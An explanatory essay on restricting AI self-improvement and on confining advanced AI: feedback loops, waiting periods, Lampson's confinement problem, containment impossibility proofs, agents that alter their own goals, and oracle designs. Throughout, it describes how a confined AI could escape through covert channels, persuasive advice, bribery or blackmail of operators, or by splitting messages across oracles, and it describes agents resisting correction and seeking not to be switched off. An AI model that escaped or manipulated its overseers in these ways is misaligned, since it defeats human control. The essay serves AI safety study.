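# Firewalling a superintelligence: blocking self-modification and restricting how AI outputs are used

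## The feedback loop and the ways to interrupt it

A firewall around an advanced AI is a rule or technical barrier that stops the AI's outputs from improving that AI or its successors, or at least delays the improvement. It is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build a better AI, which helps build a better one still. This process might produce superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task, before anyone had time to test or control it. People who favour a firewall want to stop the process, or slow each step, while still using the AI for other work.

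The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People who quote the passage, which Gizmodo reprints, often omit its final condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

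Good had been working towards this idea for years. His 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already imagined using a good enough machine to design a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, outlined a rough procedure in which people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby, educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, he suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He had therefore described both main forms of the loop (a new machine, or the same machine altered) by 1962. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none exists. He guessed that all this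 would happen in 1978.

The argument shows that a sufficiently able machine could take one step of self-improvement, but not whether more would follow or how fast. It also assumes a machine better than every human designer, though a much weaker one can begin to help build its successors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press for Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Some companies call any such feedback recursive self-improvement; others reserve the term for an AI that does the whole job alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that the phrase tends to conflate, each of which needs its own evidence: that AI can assist research, that better AI assists it more, and that the research can become autonomous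 enough to sustain itself.

### How a model is made and run

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which is set during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, images and code. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards the attempts that turn out well.

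Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a request for a travel itinerary. It doesn't change the model's weights. Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, so using more computation during inference can improve the answer. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model that let it plan, browse the web or run programs. Engineers can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon without changing the weights.

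Ordinary use, then, does not make a model more capable. A chatbot's weights are the same after it answers a million questions. Its answers can improve the system only if they are fed back into it, through a training run, an edit to the scaffold, or an engineer who gets a new idea from them. A firewall works by blocking these routes.

### Three routes back

The most literal route is self-modification, in which a system changes its own weights, code or scaffold. A simple example is a coding assistant that keeps a file of notes. After failing to run a project's tests, it finds the right command, writes it down and reads the note the next day. The system now works better, although its weights haven't changed. In a more ambitious example, an AI research agent called AIDE² rewrites agent code, and each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. *ReSI* (2026), which describes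 that system, uses three levels from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: plain self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, where each version is better at optimising the version after it. The notes file is low on that scale, but a ban on "self-modification" would still cover it if read broadly.

Outputs also return as training data, sometimes unintentionally. For example, someone posts a chatbot's soup recipe on a blog, and a year later a developer's crawler collects the blog for the next model's pre-training. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Self-improvement or self-deception?* argues that models trained on a web containing such outputs absorb their predecessors' plausible errors. Although this is an opinion rather than a measurement, it is a useful reminder that training on earlier outputs can make models worse as well as better.

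Developers also train models on AI outputs deliberately. They generate synthetic data, artificial examples that stand in for human ones, and fine-tune models using feedback from users' conversations. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts. For example, it tries a mathematics problem many times, a checker marks the answers, and the model's weights are adjusted to favour whatever worked. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation requires a strong teacher model, so it cannot push the frontier forward by itself, but it spreads capabilities to other developers even when the teacher's weights are secret.

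Finally, outputs return as research, such as code, experiments, ideas and chip designs, though the successor may never see a word that the older model wrote. For example, an engineer might ask for a script to remove junk pages from a training set, which makes the next model a little better. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, counts data-filtering code among the "mundane and unremarkable" uses of AI inside his industry. In a less mundane case, a Claude model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, according to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown in a company video transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Moving to a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months.

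Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). AI took on engineering work first. Staff used to copy short snippets of code from a chat window, but agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage of the company's timeline, which is undated and labeled "closing the loop", agents build and train models themselves. Hardware takes longer to improve because, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, work such as manufacturing better chips involves physical handling that nobody can speed up at will.

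An agent can use all three routes in one afternoon by fixing a bug in a training pipeline, recording the lesson in its memory, and leaving a transcript that the developer may later train on. Blocking one route leaves the other two open.

### Open and closed loops

Control engineers call a system open-loop if its inputs do not depend on its outputs. A toaster on a timer, for example, heats for two minutes whatever the state of the bread. A closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, feeds its outputs back in as inputs. The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* applies this distinction to AI. An open-loop AI may be very good at its task, but someone else has to improve it, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the improvement is wise. The essay therefore proposes restricting AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process that involves a human.

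The same essay acknowledges three ways feedback can persist. A model with frozen weights still adapts if it has a memory. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when joined together. People also keep improving open-loop AIs, so those AIs become part of a larger loop that includes the people.

This last leak is the hardest to stop. Suppose a company freezes a model's weights, wipes its memory after every conversation and keeps its text out of every training set. A researcher asks the model why a training run keeps failing, reads the answer, and changes a setting in the run that produces the next model. This closes the feedback loop through the researcher, even though no file crossed a barrier. To prevent it, the company would have to forbid researchers from asking such questions or from acting on the answers.

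Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes the human-assisted loop as the normal case. He treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, staff and laboratories included, and describes the loop with four quantities. The gain, *a*, is how much a more capable AI could raise later research productivity. The share χ, between 0 and 1, is how much of that gain survives review, testing and integration to reach a successor. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. The delay, τ, is the time an improvement takes to come back as greater research ability. The first three combine into a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use:

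R = χ × *a* / σ

If R is above 1, a small improvement produces larger ones in later cycles, but if R is below 1, its effects die away. In a hypothetical case with a gain of 3, a hardening rate of 2 and a share of 80%, R is 1.2, so the loop amplifies improvements. Cutting the share to 60% lowers R to 0.9.

Firewalls can affect different terms in the formula. A barrier that keeps outputs out of the next model lowers χ and can bring R below 1. A waiting period, during which a new model may not be used to make AI more capable, mainly lengthens τ, which does not appear in R. In Burtsev's model, a longer delay slows an amplifying loop but does not make it fade, though rising difficulty may make it fade later. When research moves fast, the growth rate approaches ln R / τ, so doubling the delay halves the rate. These results are theoretical. Burtsev offers his numerical scenarios as demonstrations,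 and the quantities still need to be measured in real companies. He also warns that fast progress does not prove that R exceeds 1, since money, chips and human effort can produce it too.

His extension to several organisations is more awkward for anyone designing a firewall, because a barrier inside one laboratory doesn't stop gains from spreading between laboratories. Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and share tools, so a gain in one raises productivity in another. If two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and a further 0.5 from their rival's, each would be below 1 alone, but together they reach 1.2.

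A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* objected that a chatbot rereading its own last sentence has not closed a loop in the control engineer's sense, because some evaluation of how well the output served its purpose must also be fed back. *From AGI to ASI* treats evaluation as one of the most likely practical limits on self-improvement, which may stall or degenerate if reliable ways of scoring results do not grow as fast as the results. A firewall could therefore withhold the scores and let the text through. It could also limit the size of each adjustment. According to the same commenter, factories have run self-adjusting control systems this way since the 1990s.

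### What a firewall leaves running

Sealing an AI off entirely would stop the feedback, but nobody could read its answers or use them for anything else, such as treating a patient or balancing a budget. A firewall lets the answers out and restricts what AI developers do with them.

Unlike a firewall, a halt to AI development would also stop human researchers from continuing with their own ideas and older models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He likens a waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, note that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting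 group AI Futures Project, finds waiting periods promising but would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

Such a rule must specify which flow it blocks, for which models, and for how long. Amodei's proposal would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Customers could use the model during that time. Because the rule depends on the word "significantly", a developer might improve a model in many small steps without triggering it. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the rule would apply to every increment. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, which it says it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026)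 attributes the choice of 14 days to the tension between safety and investors' pressure to keep pace.

Restrictions can also depend on who is using the model. In June 2026 Anthropic announced hidden safeguards that would make its Fable 5 model less effective at helping outsiders with frontier model development, such as pre-training pipelines and chip design. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison recorded that researchers were furious and the company retreated. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) suggested the reverse, that the laboratory with the top-ranked model be barred from using it for frontier work while everyone else may do so. He argued that the frontier then cannot advance "by definition", though he added that he did not want to slow self-improvement at all. But the frontier could still advance, because rivals with access to the best model could use it to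 build a better one. The ban would then pass to the new leader, whose model would be more advanced than the previous leader's.

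## What theory says about confining a system that can improve itself

Any firewall depends on being able to control where a program's outputs go. Computer scientists were working on a simpler version of that problem in the early 1970s, when many customers shared one large computer. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, such as one that calculates the customer's taxes. The customer has to give the program private figures and wants to be sure that it can't pass them to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

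Lampson listed the ways a program can leak a user's data to the program's owner. It can keep the data in memory until the owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can encode the data in the user's bill, because the owner must receive a copy. It can also vary how hard it works, so that another program on the same machine can detect the slowdowns and decode them. Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. A covert channel may be very slow, but as long as the program has any effect on the machine's performance, a suitable code will get the message through.

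Lampson first requires that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but this is impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He therefore allows calls to programs the customer trusts, and requires that any untrusted program it calls also be confined. For the remaining channels, the customer decides in advance what may go into them, and the operating system enforces the decision, slowing the program down if necessary.

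According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that operators could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson's less demanding alternative was to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate. How much this helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a second, copying out a model with 100 billion eight-bit weights would take about 25,000 years, while copying out a paragraph describing a better training method would take two hours.

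In Lampson's confinement problem, the customer is also entitled to the program's answer, so even a perfect solution would not stop a researcher from using that answer to build the next model. His rule about called programs is closer to what a firewall needs, because the restriction follows the output. An AI company would have to extend that rule from programs to people and projects.

### Speed, motive and observation

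Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" for a mind much faster than its keepers. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought such a prisoner would surely need only a few years of their own time to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Five years for the prisoner would feel like about two and a half minutes to the masters.

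Vinge called a mind that is superhuman only in speed "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a single human insight.

In the speed argument, the prisoner has a long time to prepare each message, but the masters still decide how many messages to read and how long to wait before acting. They may also control how fast the prisoner thinks. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that people who run an AI inside a simulation can slow the simulation down while they study it. But slowing it down doesn't help them judge the AI's advice. If an AI company cannot tell good advice from bad and follows it anyway when designing its next model, the firewall has failed even though the AI is still confined.

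It isn't obvious why a machine would want to get out, as Vinge's prisoner does. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known answer in 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Better algorithms, more computing power and not being switched off would all help it win. It therefore has a reason to improve itself, although nobody programmed it to want improvement.

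Omohundro then asked whether the robot's makers could lock up the hardware and keep the robot from learning how to reach its own code. He thought this would not be enough, because a capable enough system with enough to gain would treat the lock as one more problem to solve in pursuing its goal. It might look for a weakness in the software that runs it, or persuade an operator to make the change.

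This argument applies to systems that pursue a goal over time and understand their own situation. Such a system has less reason to try to get around a block on self-modification if it expects to gain little from improving itself or to lose a lot by trying. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper that an AI of ordinary design could end up with such drives, but treats the claim that it very likely would as separate and stronger. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to express them mathematically.

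Chalmers imagined building AI inside a virtual world whose laws let nothing out, an ideal he called a "leakproof singularity". But people can't learn anything from such a world without observing it, and observing it lets out information that affects them, so only a system that nobody could observe would be leakproof. He argued that information should not leak in either, because an AI that knows about its observers can work out how to influence them. Today's models don't meet that condition, since developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

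Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. He still recommended imperfect confinement for early AI systems, so that people could study them before giving them more access. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) similarly treats containment as a way to test an AI while developers work on more lasting forms of safety. It also warns against relying on disconnection from the internet, which does not stop an AI from tampering with its tests, its monitors or its hardware.

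### A proof that no checker can catch every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that gives its own code to the first and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, making the prediction wrong.

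The proof about harm goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a program called Harm exists. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only computes, cut off from the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then carries out some explicitly harmful action.
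4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. It therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. Nobody has to run HaltHarm itself. A report of "harmful" means that T stops, and a report of "harmless" means that it runs forever.
6. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

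Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as running a program if and only if it is harmless, which requires a procedure, Harm, to decide whether a program is harmful. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and would take the state of the world as its input, so containing it would mean deciding harm for every possible program, which no algorithm can do. They also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If "helps to build a better AI" could be defined as such a property, no algorithm could screen every possible program for it either.

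The result concerns a single checker for all programs, but engineers usually need to check a particular one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this objection. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints one sentence and stops is easy to predict. In formal verification, engineers write programs whose behavior they can prove mathematically, and they have done this for an operating system.

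Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, which require the whole world as input. CSER answered that being able to run any program in principle doesn't force a system to do so. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons. Designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

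Another way to avoid the theorem's limit is to use a checker that doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It can report either "proved safe" or "not proved", and the operator can refuse to run anything in the second group. For example, it might accept only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and no instruction touches a file or a network, both of which it could establish from the code. The checker would reject many harmless programs, but computability theory does not rule it out. Alfonseca and colleagues expected that any practical checker would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This checker's only errors would be rejections of safe programs, provided that its definition of safety is right.

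Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems, describes a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy" that relies on mathematical proof and cryptographic complexity to limit even a superintelligence. If the proof rules are sound and the definition of "safe" is correct, no system, however clever, can produce a valid proof that an unsafe program is safe.

Time limits also weaken the impossibility result. An engineer can find out whether an isolated program does something in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. A neural network produces each word by a fixed sequence of arithmetic that always finishes. Checking for harm is still difficult in practice because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm, or a model of the world good enough to calculate what a page of advice will lead to. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences.

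Proof is therefore more useful for some of a firewall's restrictions than for others. Engineers could in principle prove that a program cannot write to the file that holds its weights. But no one can determine by inspecting the program whether its answer will help someone train a better model, because that depends on what the reader does next.

### When an agent would change its own goals

Locks and checkers are meant to prevent an AI from altering itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked instead which kinds of agent would want to alter themselves. They expected this approach to be more robust, since a highly intelligent agent would probably find a way to modify itself.

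In the paper's model, an agent has a policy, which is the rule by which it chooses actions, and a utility function, which gives what has happened so far a score between 0 and 1. At each step the agent acts on the world, chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step, and receives an observation. The model lets it make any change at any time. In the paper's example, an agent that earns rewards for playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1.

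Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future. Write u₁ for its present utility function and u₂, u₃ and so on for the ones it will have later. Write h₁, h₂ and so on for the history after one step, two steps and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives distant steps less weight, and E is the average over the futures that the agent expects. A realistic agent values an action at

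Q = E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

It scores the whole future by its present utility function, and its predictions allow for the different behaviour of its altered self. A hedonistic agent values the action at

Q = E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

so that whatever utility function it holds at each later point does the scoring. The third type, the ignorant agent, uses u₁ throughout, as the realistic agent does, but predicts the future as if its present policy would continue whatever it changes.

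As a made-up example, suppose γ is 0.9, so a score of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Playing properly earns an average of 0.6 a step, for a total of 6. The hedonistic agent submits the command because that gets it 10. The realistic agent foresees that its altered self would have no reason to win and might average only 0.1 a step by its present score, for a total of 1, so it keeps its utility function. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as before, for a total of 6 whether or not it submits the command, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident.

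Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy makes only harmless changes. If a new policy would do worse, as judged by u₁, after even one possible observation, adopting it would lower the agent's expected total utility, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. The agent therefore rejects the change, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Hibbard had reached a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which assumed that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

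A realistic agent with the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. One meant to learn its goals gradually may alter itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with what it observes, for example by changing the chessboard program so that it reports a win. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it.

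The more important limit for a firewall is that the theorem covers only changes that make an agent serve its original goal less well. The agents in the model already choose the best available action by their own standards, so they cannot become more capable. Everitt and colleagues mention that some self-modifications may be beneficial, such as those that save computing time, and they consider it an advantage that their approach does not punish these. An agent with a perfectly stable goal would still have the reason Omohundro gave for making itself faster.

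### The successor gap

Even if a ban on self-modification worked perfectly, an AI might still write a better AI and run it. In the model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a change to the agent itself. The ban forbids only changes to the agent, and writing a new program is an action in the world. A realistic agent would write and run such a program whenever it expected a better result by its present utility function.

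A single system can also improve while its code stays fixed. A commenter on *Why exactly do we want "recursive self-improvement" anyways?* pointed out that a running program can improve by altering its data, its rules of thumb or a virtual machine inside it. Under Everitt and colleagues' definitions, ordinary learning algorithms do not modify their policy, because they follow one fixed rule for turning experience into action, even though their behaviour changes as experience builds up. A law that used this definition of self-modification would exempt learning.

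"Self" is no easier to define. After several rounds of rewriting, little of the original code may remain, and lawyers could argue about whether the result is an edited system or a new one. A rule that forbids an AI from helping to produce a more capable AI avoids this argument but requires a way to measure capability. Lampson's rule for called programs suggests a partial remedy, which is to run every program that a confined system writes under the same confinement, so that the system gains no freedom by writing one. This fails if a person reads the program, understands the idea and writes a new version, because the rule covers only programs that the system writes.

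Chalmers suggested putting the restriction inside the AI. Designers could make the first systems strongly averse to creating further systems, study them, and only then decide whether to build a second generation, which would have the same aversion. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and considered it very far from foolproof. Values can also get lost between generations. In a crisis, for example, an AI might create a powerful successor immediately, without time to get the successor's values right.

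Such an aversion might arise without anyone designing it. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, applies the familiar arguments for why people should worry about building a more capable AI to the AI itself. He argues that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, including those its own improvement would produce. The realistic agent in the theorem does not have this worry because it can copy its utility function exactly and foresee the consequences. A neural network has no separate, readable utility function to copy, so Salib's argument may suit real systems better. But it applies to an AI that decides for itself whether to build a successor, and an AI may help build one simply because a company's staff asked it to.

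### Layers, and where they stop

If no single barrier is reliable, developers can combine several. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 containment measures and arranges them in four levels, modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant. The first level is a design that fails safely. The second limits the AI's capabilities, prevents self-improvement and shuts the system down at the first sign of a treacherous turn, the moment when an AI starts to act against its owners. The third isolates the AI from the outside world, and the fourth is a set of emergency measures for an AI that has escaped.

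Turchin would confine an AI mainly by preventing unlimited self-improvement, much as a reactor's operators concentrate on keeping the chain reaction steady and treat the concrete shell as a backup. He thinks defenders have an advantage because an AI that isn't yet superintelligent would need a way to improve itself that is simple enough for it to invent and discreet enough to escape notice. For example, building a model of itself to experiment on would more than double its use of computing power, which a monitor could detect.

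Turchin also proposes rationing the use of powerful oracles, which are AIs restricted to answering questions. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is about 90%. It falls to 37% for 10,000 uses and to practically zero for a million. He therefore wants people to save the most powerful system for rare questions and use narrower AI for everything else. For example, they might use the oracle once to write the code for a narrow AI that searches for life-extending drugs. This would limit use of the oracle, but a strict firewall might forbid it because one AI would be building another.

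Layered barriers help most when they fail independently. Four barriers that each fail one time in ten would let through one attempt in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated, but one in ten if the same weakness defeated them all. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining dissimilar mechanisms with intrusion detection, so that a bug in one does not compromise the rest. Critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at, and they saw no reason to think any would hold against an intelligence greater than a human's. Such an adversary could study each barrier in turn, so its ability would make their failures related.

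Turchin accepts this limit. His layers are meant to keep an AI from becoming superintelligent, and he does not expect them to contain one that already is. Using IQ as a rough measure of ability, he suggests that an oracle with an IQ of 100 could run a billion times without being able to take over the world, although it might still cause accidents. He considers an oracle with an IQ of 1,000 unsafe to run even once. Nobody knows what level of ability makes an AI dangerous. Turchin thinks it depends on a combination of skills such as coding, general knowledge of the world and problem-solving, so a developer could not find the threshold with a single test of intelligence.

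## Designs that limit what an AI's answers can do

Turchin suggests rationing an oracle, which limits how often people use it but not what each answer can do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle in *Thinking inside the box*. They were looking for an easier problem than giving a superintelligence the right goals, but found that even an oracle presents "considerable challenges". *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes their argument that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with its users' aims.

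Even a perfectly confined oracle can influence people through its answers, for example by bribing or blackmailing its operator. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) therefore designed for the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would eventually free it, and getting free earns the highest reward. An ordinary oracle would then always give an answer that frees it.

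The two designs are meant to stop an oracle from manipulating people. A firewall must also deal with answers that are honest and correct but help someone build a more capable AI.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden. Most of the time, the operators switch the oracle off with zero reward and then read what it wrote. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. The reward is

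R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula that gives the highest average score for stating the true expected value. One such rule is S = 2oF − o².

For example, suppose the operators hide one answer in 100 and ask for a company's profit, which will be 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. The best answer is 6, which scores 2 × 6 × 6 − 36 = 36 when hidden, or 0.36 on average over all cases. An answer of 7 scores 35 when hidden, or 0.35 on average. A message that persuades the operator to release the oracle earns nothing extra, because the reward is zero if the operator reads it, whatever happens next, and a hidden message persuades nobody.

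Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made a profit of 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the forecast stayed hidden. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was still predicting the profit if nobody had read the forecast.

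People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the AI's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the prediction to prove false once they hear it. For example, a factory owner wants to know which machine will catch fire if nobody intervenes. But *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that when the outcome depends on what people believe, the answer describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it already knows that its premise, that nobody would read it, is false.

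The design also takes a lot of work to run. If the operators hide one answer in 100, they must ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. Someone must also make sure that the outcome can be measured when the answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment in those cases. The operators also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that avoids some of this work because erasures happen only inside the model that the AI uses for planning.

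None of this prevents the oracle from helping to build a better AI. A company could ask a counterfactual oracle, "What will our next model score on this test if we double its training data?" The question suits this design because a computer can score the answer automatically. The oracle would have no incentive to manipulate anyone, but its forecast would still help the company decide how to spend its money.

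### A fixed list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list people have drawn up in advance. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", so the oracle is unlikely to be able to persuade anyone to do anything. For longer lists, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. For example, an oracle asked which company's shares will do best over a week might get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the others.

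Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which announcing an answer does not change which answer is best. Questions are worst when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might spread a dangerous message over several answers, each harmless by itself.

Limiting the information in each answer does not limit the total an oracle can release. A choice among 1,024 answers carries 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power, so 10,000 such answers carry 100,000 bits. At 8 bits per character, that is 12,500 characters, enough for a program of a few hundred lines. A paragraph describing a better training method, at about 7,200 bits, would take 720 answers. If 1,000 employees asked 10 questions each, they could reach 10,000 answers in a day. To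 limit the total, a company would need a single cap covering every user and every copy of the oracle.

These figures are upper limits on how much a secret message could contain. If someone checks that the oracle answers each question correctly, it has much less freedom to encode anything else. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how the check can fail. Suppose the designers believe that 5 bits is the longest safe message but need an answer from a list of 1,024, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can verify the first half before seeing the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, the designers would have to verify the first oracle's half, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the next.

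An engineer could also extract a program openly by asking about one design choice at a time. The number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of how much it helps. If a company has 1,024 candidate training recipes, the 10 bits that identify the best one could save it 1,023 trial runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves suggest asking an oracle which of several research projects, in fields including machine learning, is most likely to succeed. They would fund the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

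Users of this design give up explanations and new ideas. The oracle can pick the most promising molecule from a chemist's list of 1,000, but it cannot suggest one that is not on the list.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings, ℓ for its error on a case Z, and D(θ) for the data that the world produces when people act on that model's predictions. A model θ* is performatively stable if

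θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), for Z drawn from D(θ*)

In other words, once people act on the model's predictions, no other settings would fit the resulting data better. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so mathematicians call it a fixed point. In the company example, a published forecast p produces a profit of 4.2 + 0.6p, which equals p only at 10.5. If a forecaster publishes 6, the profit is 7.8. If the forecaster then publishes 7.8, the profit is 8.88, and each further round brings the forecast closer to 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if the error function has the right shape and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the world.

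There may be more than one fixed point. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the oracle predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a reward for accuracy does not determine which one the oracle gives. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* concludes that when there are several fixed points, "choosing among them is an act". *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) suggests training methods that reach a fixed point without optimising for a particular one, so that the choice depends on accidents such as where training began.

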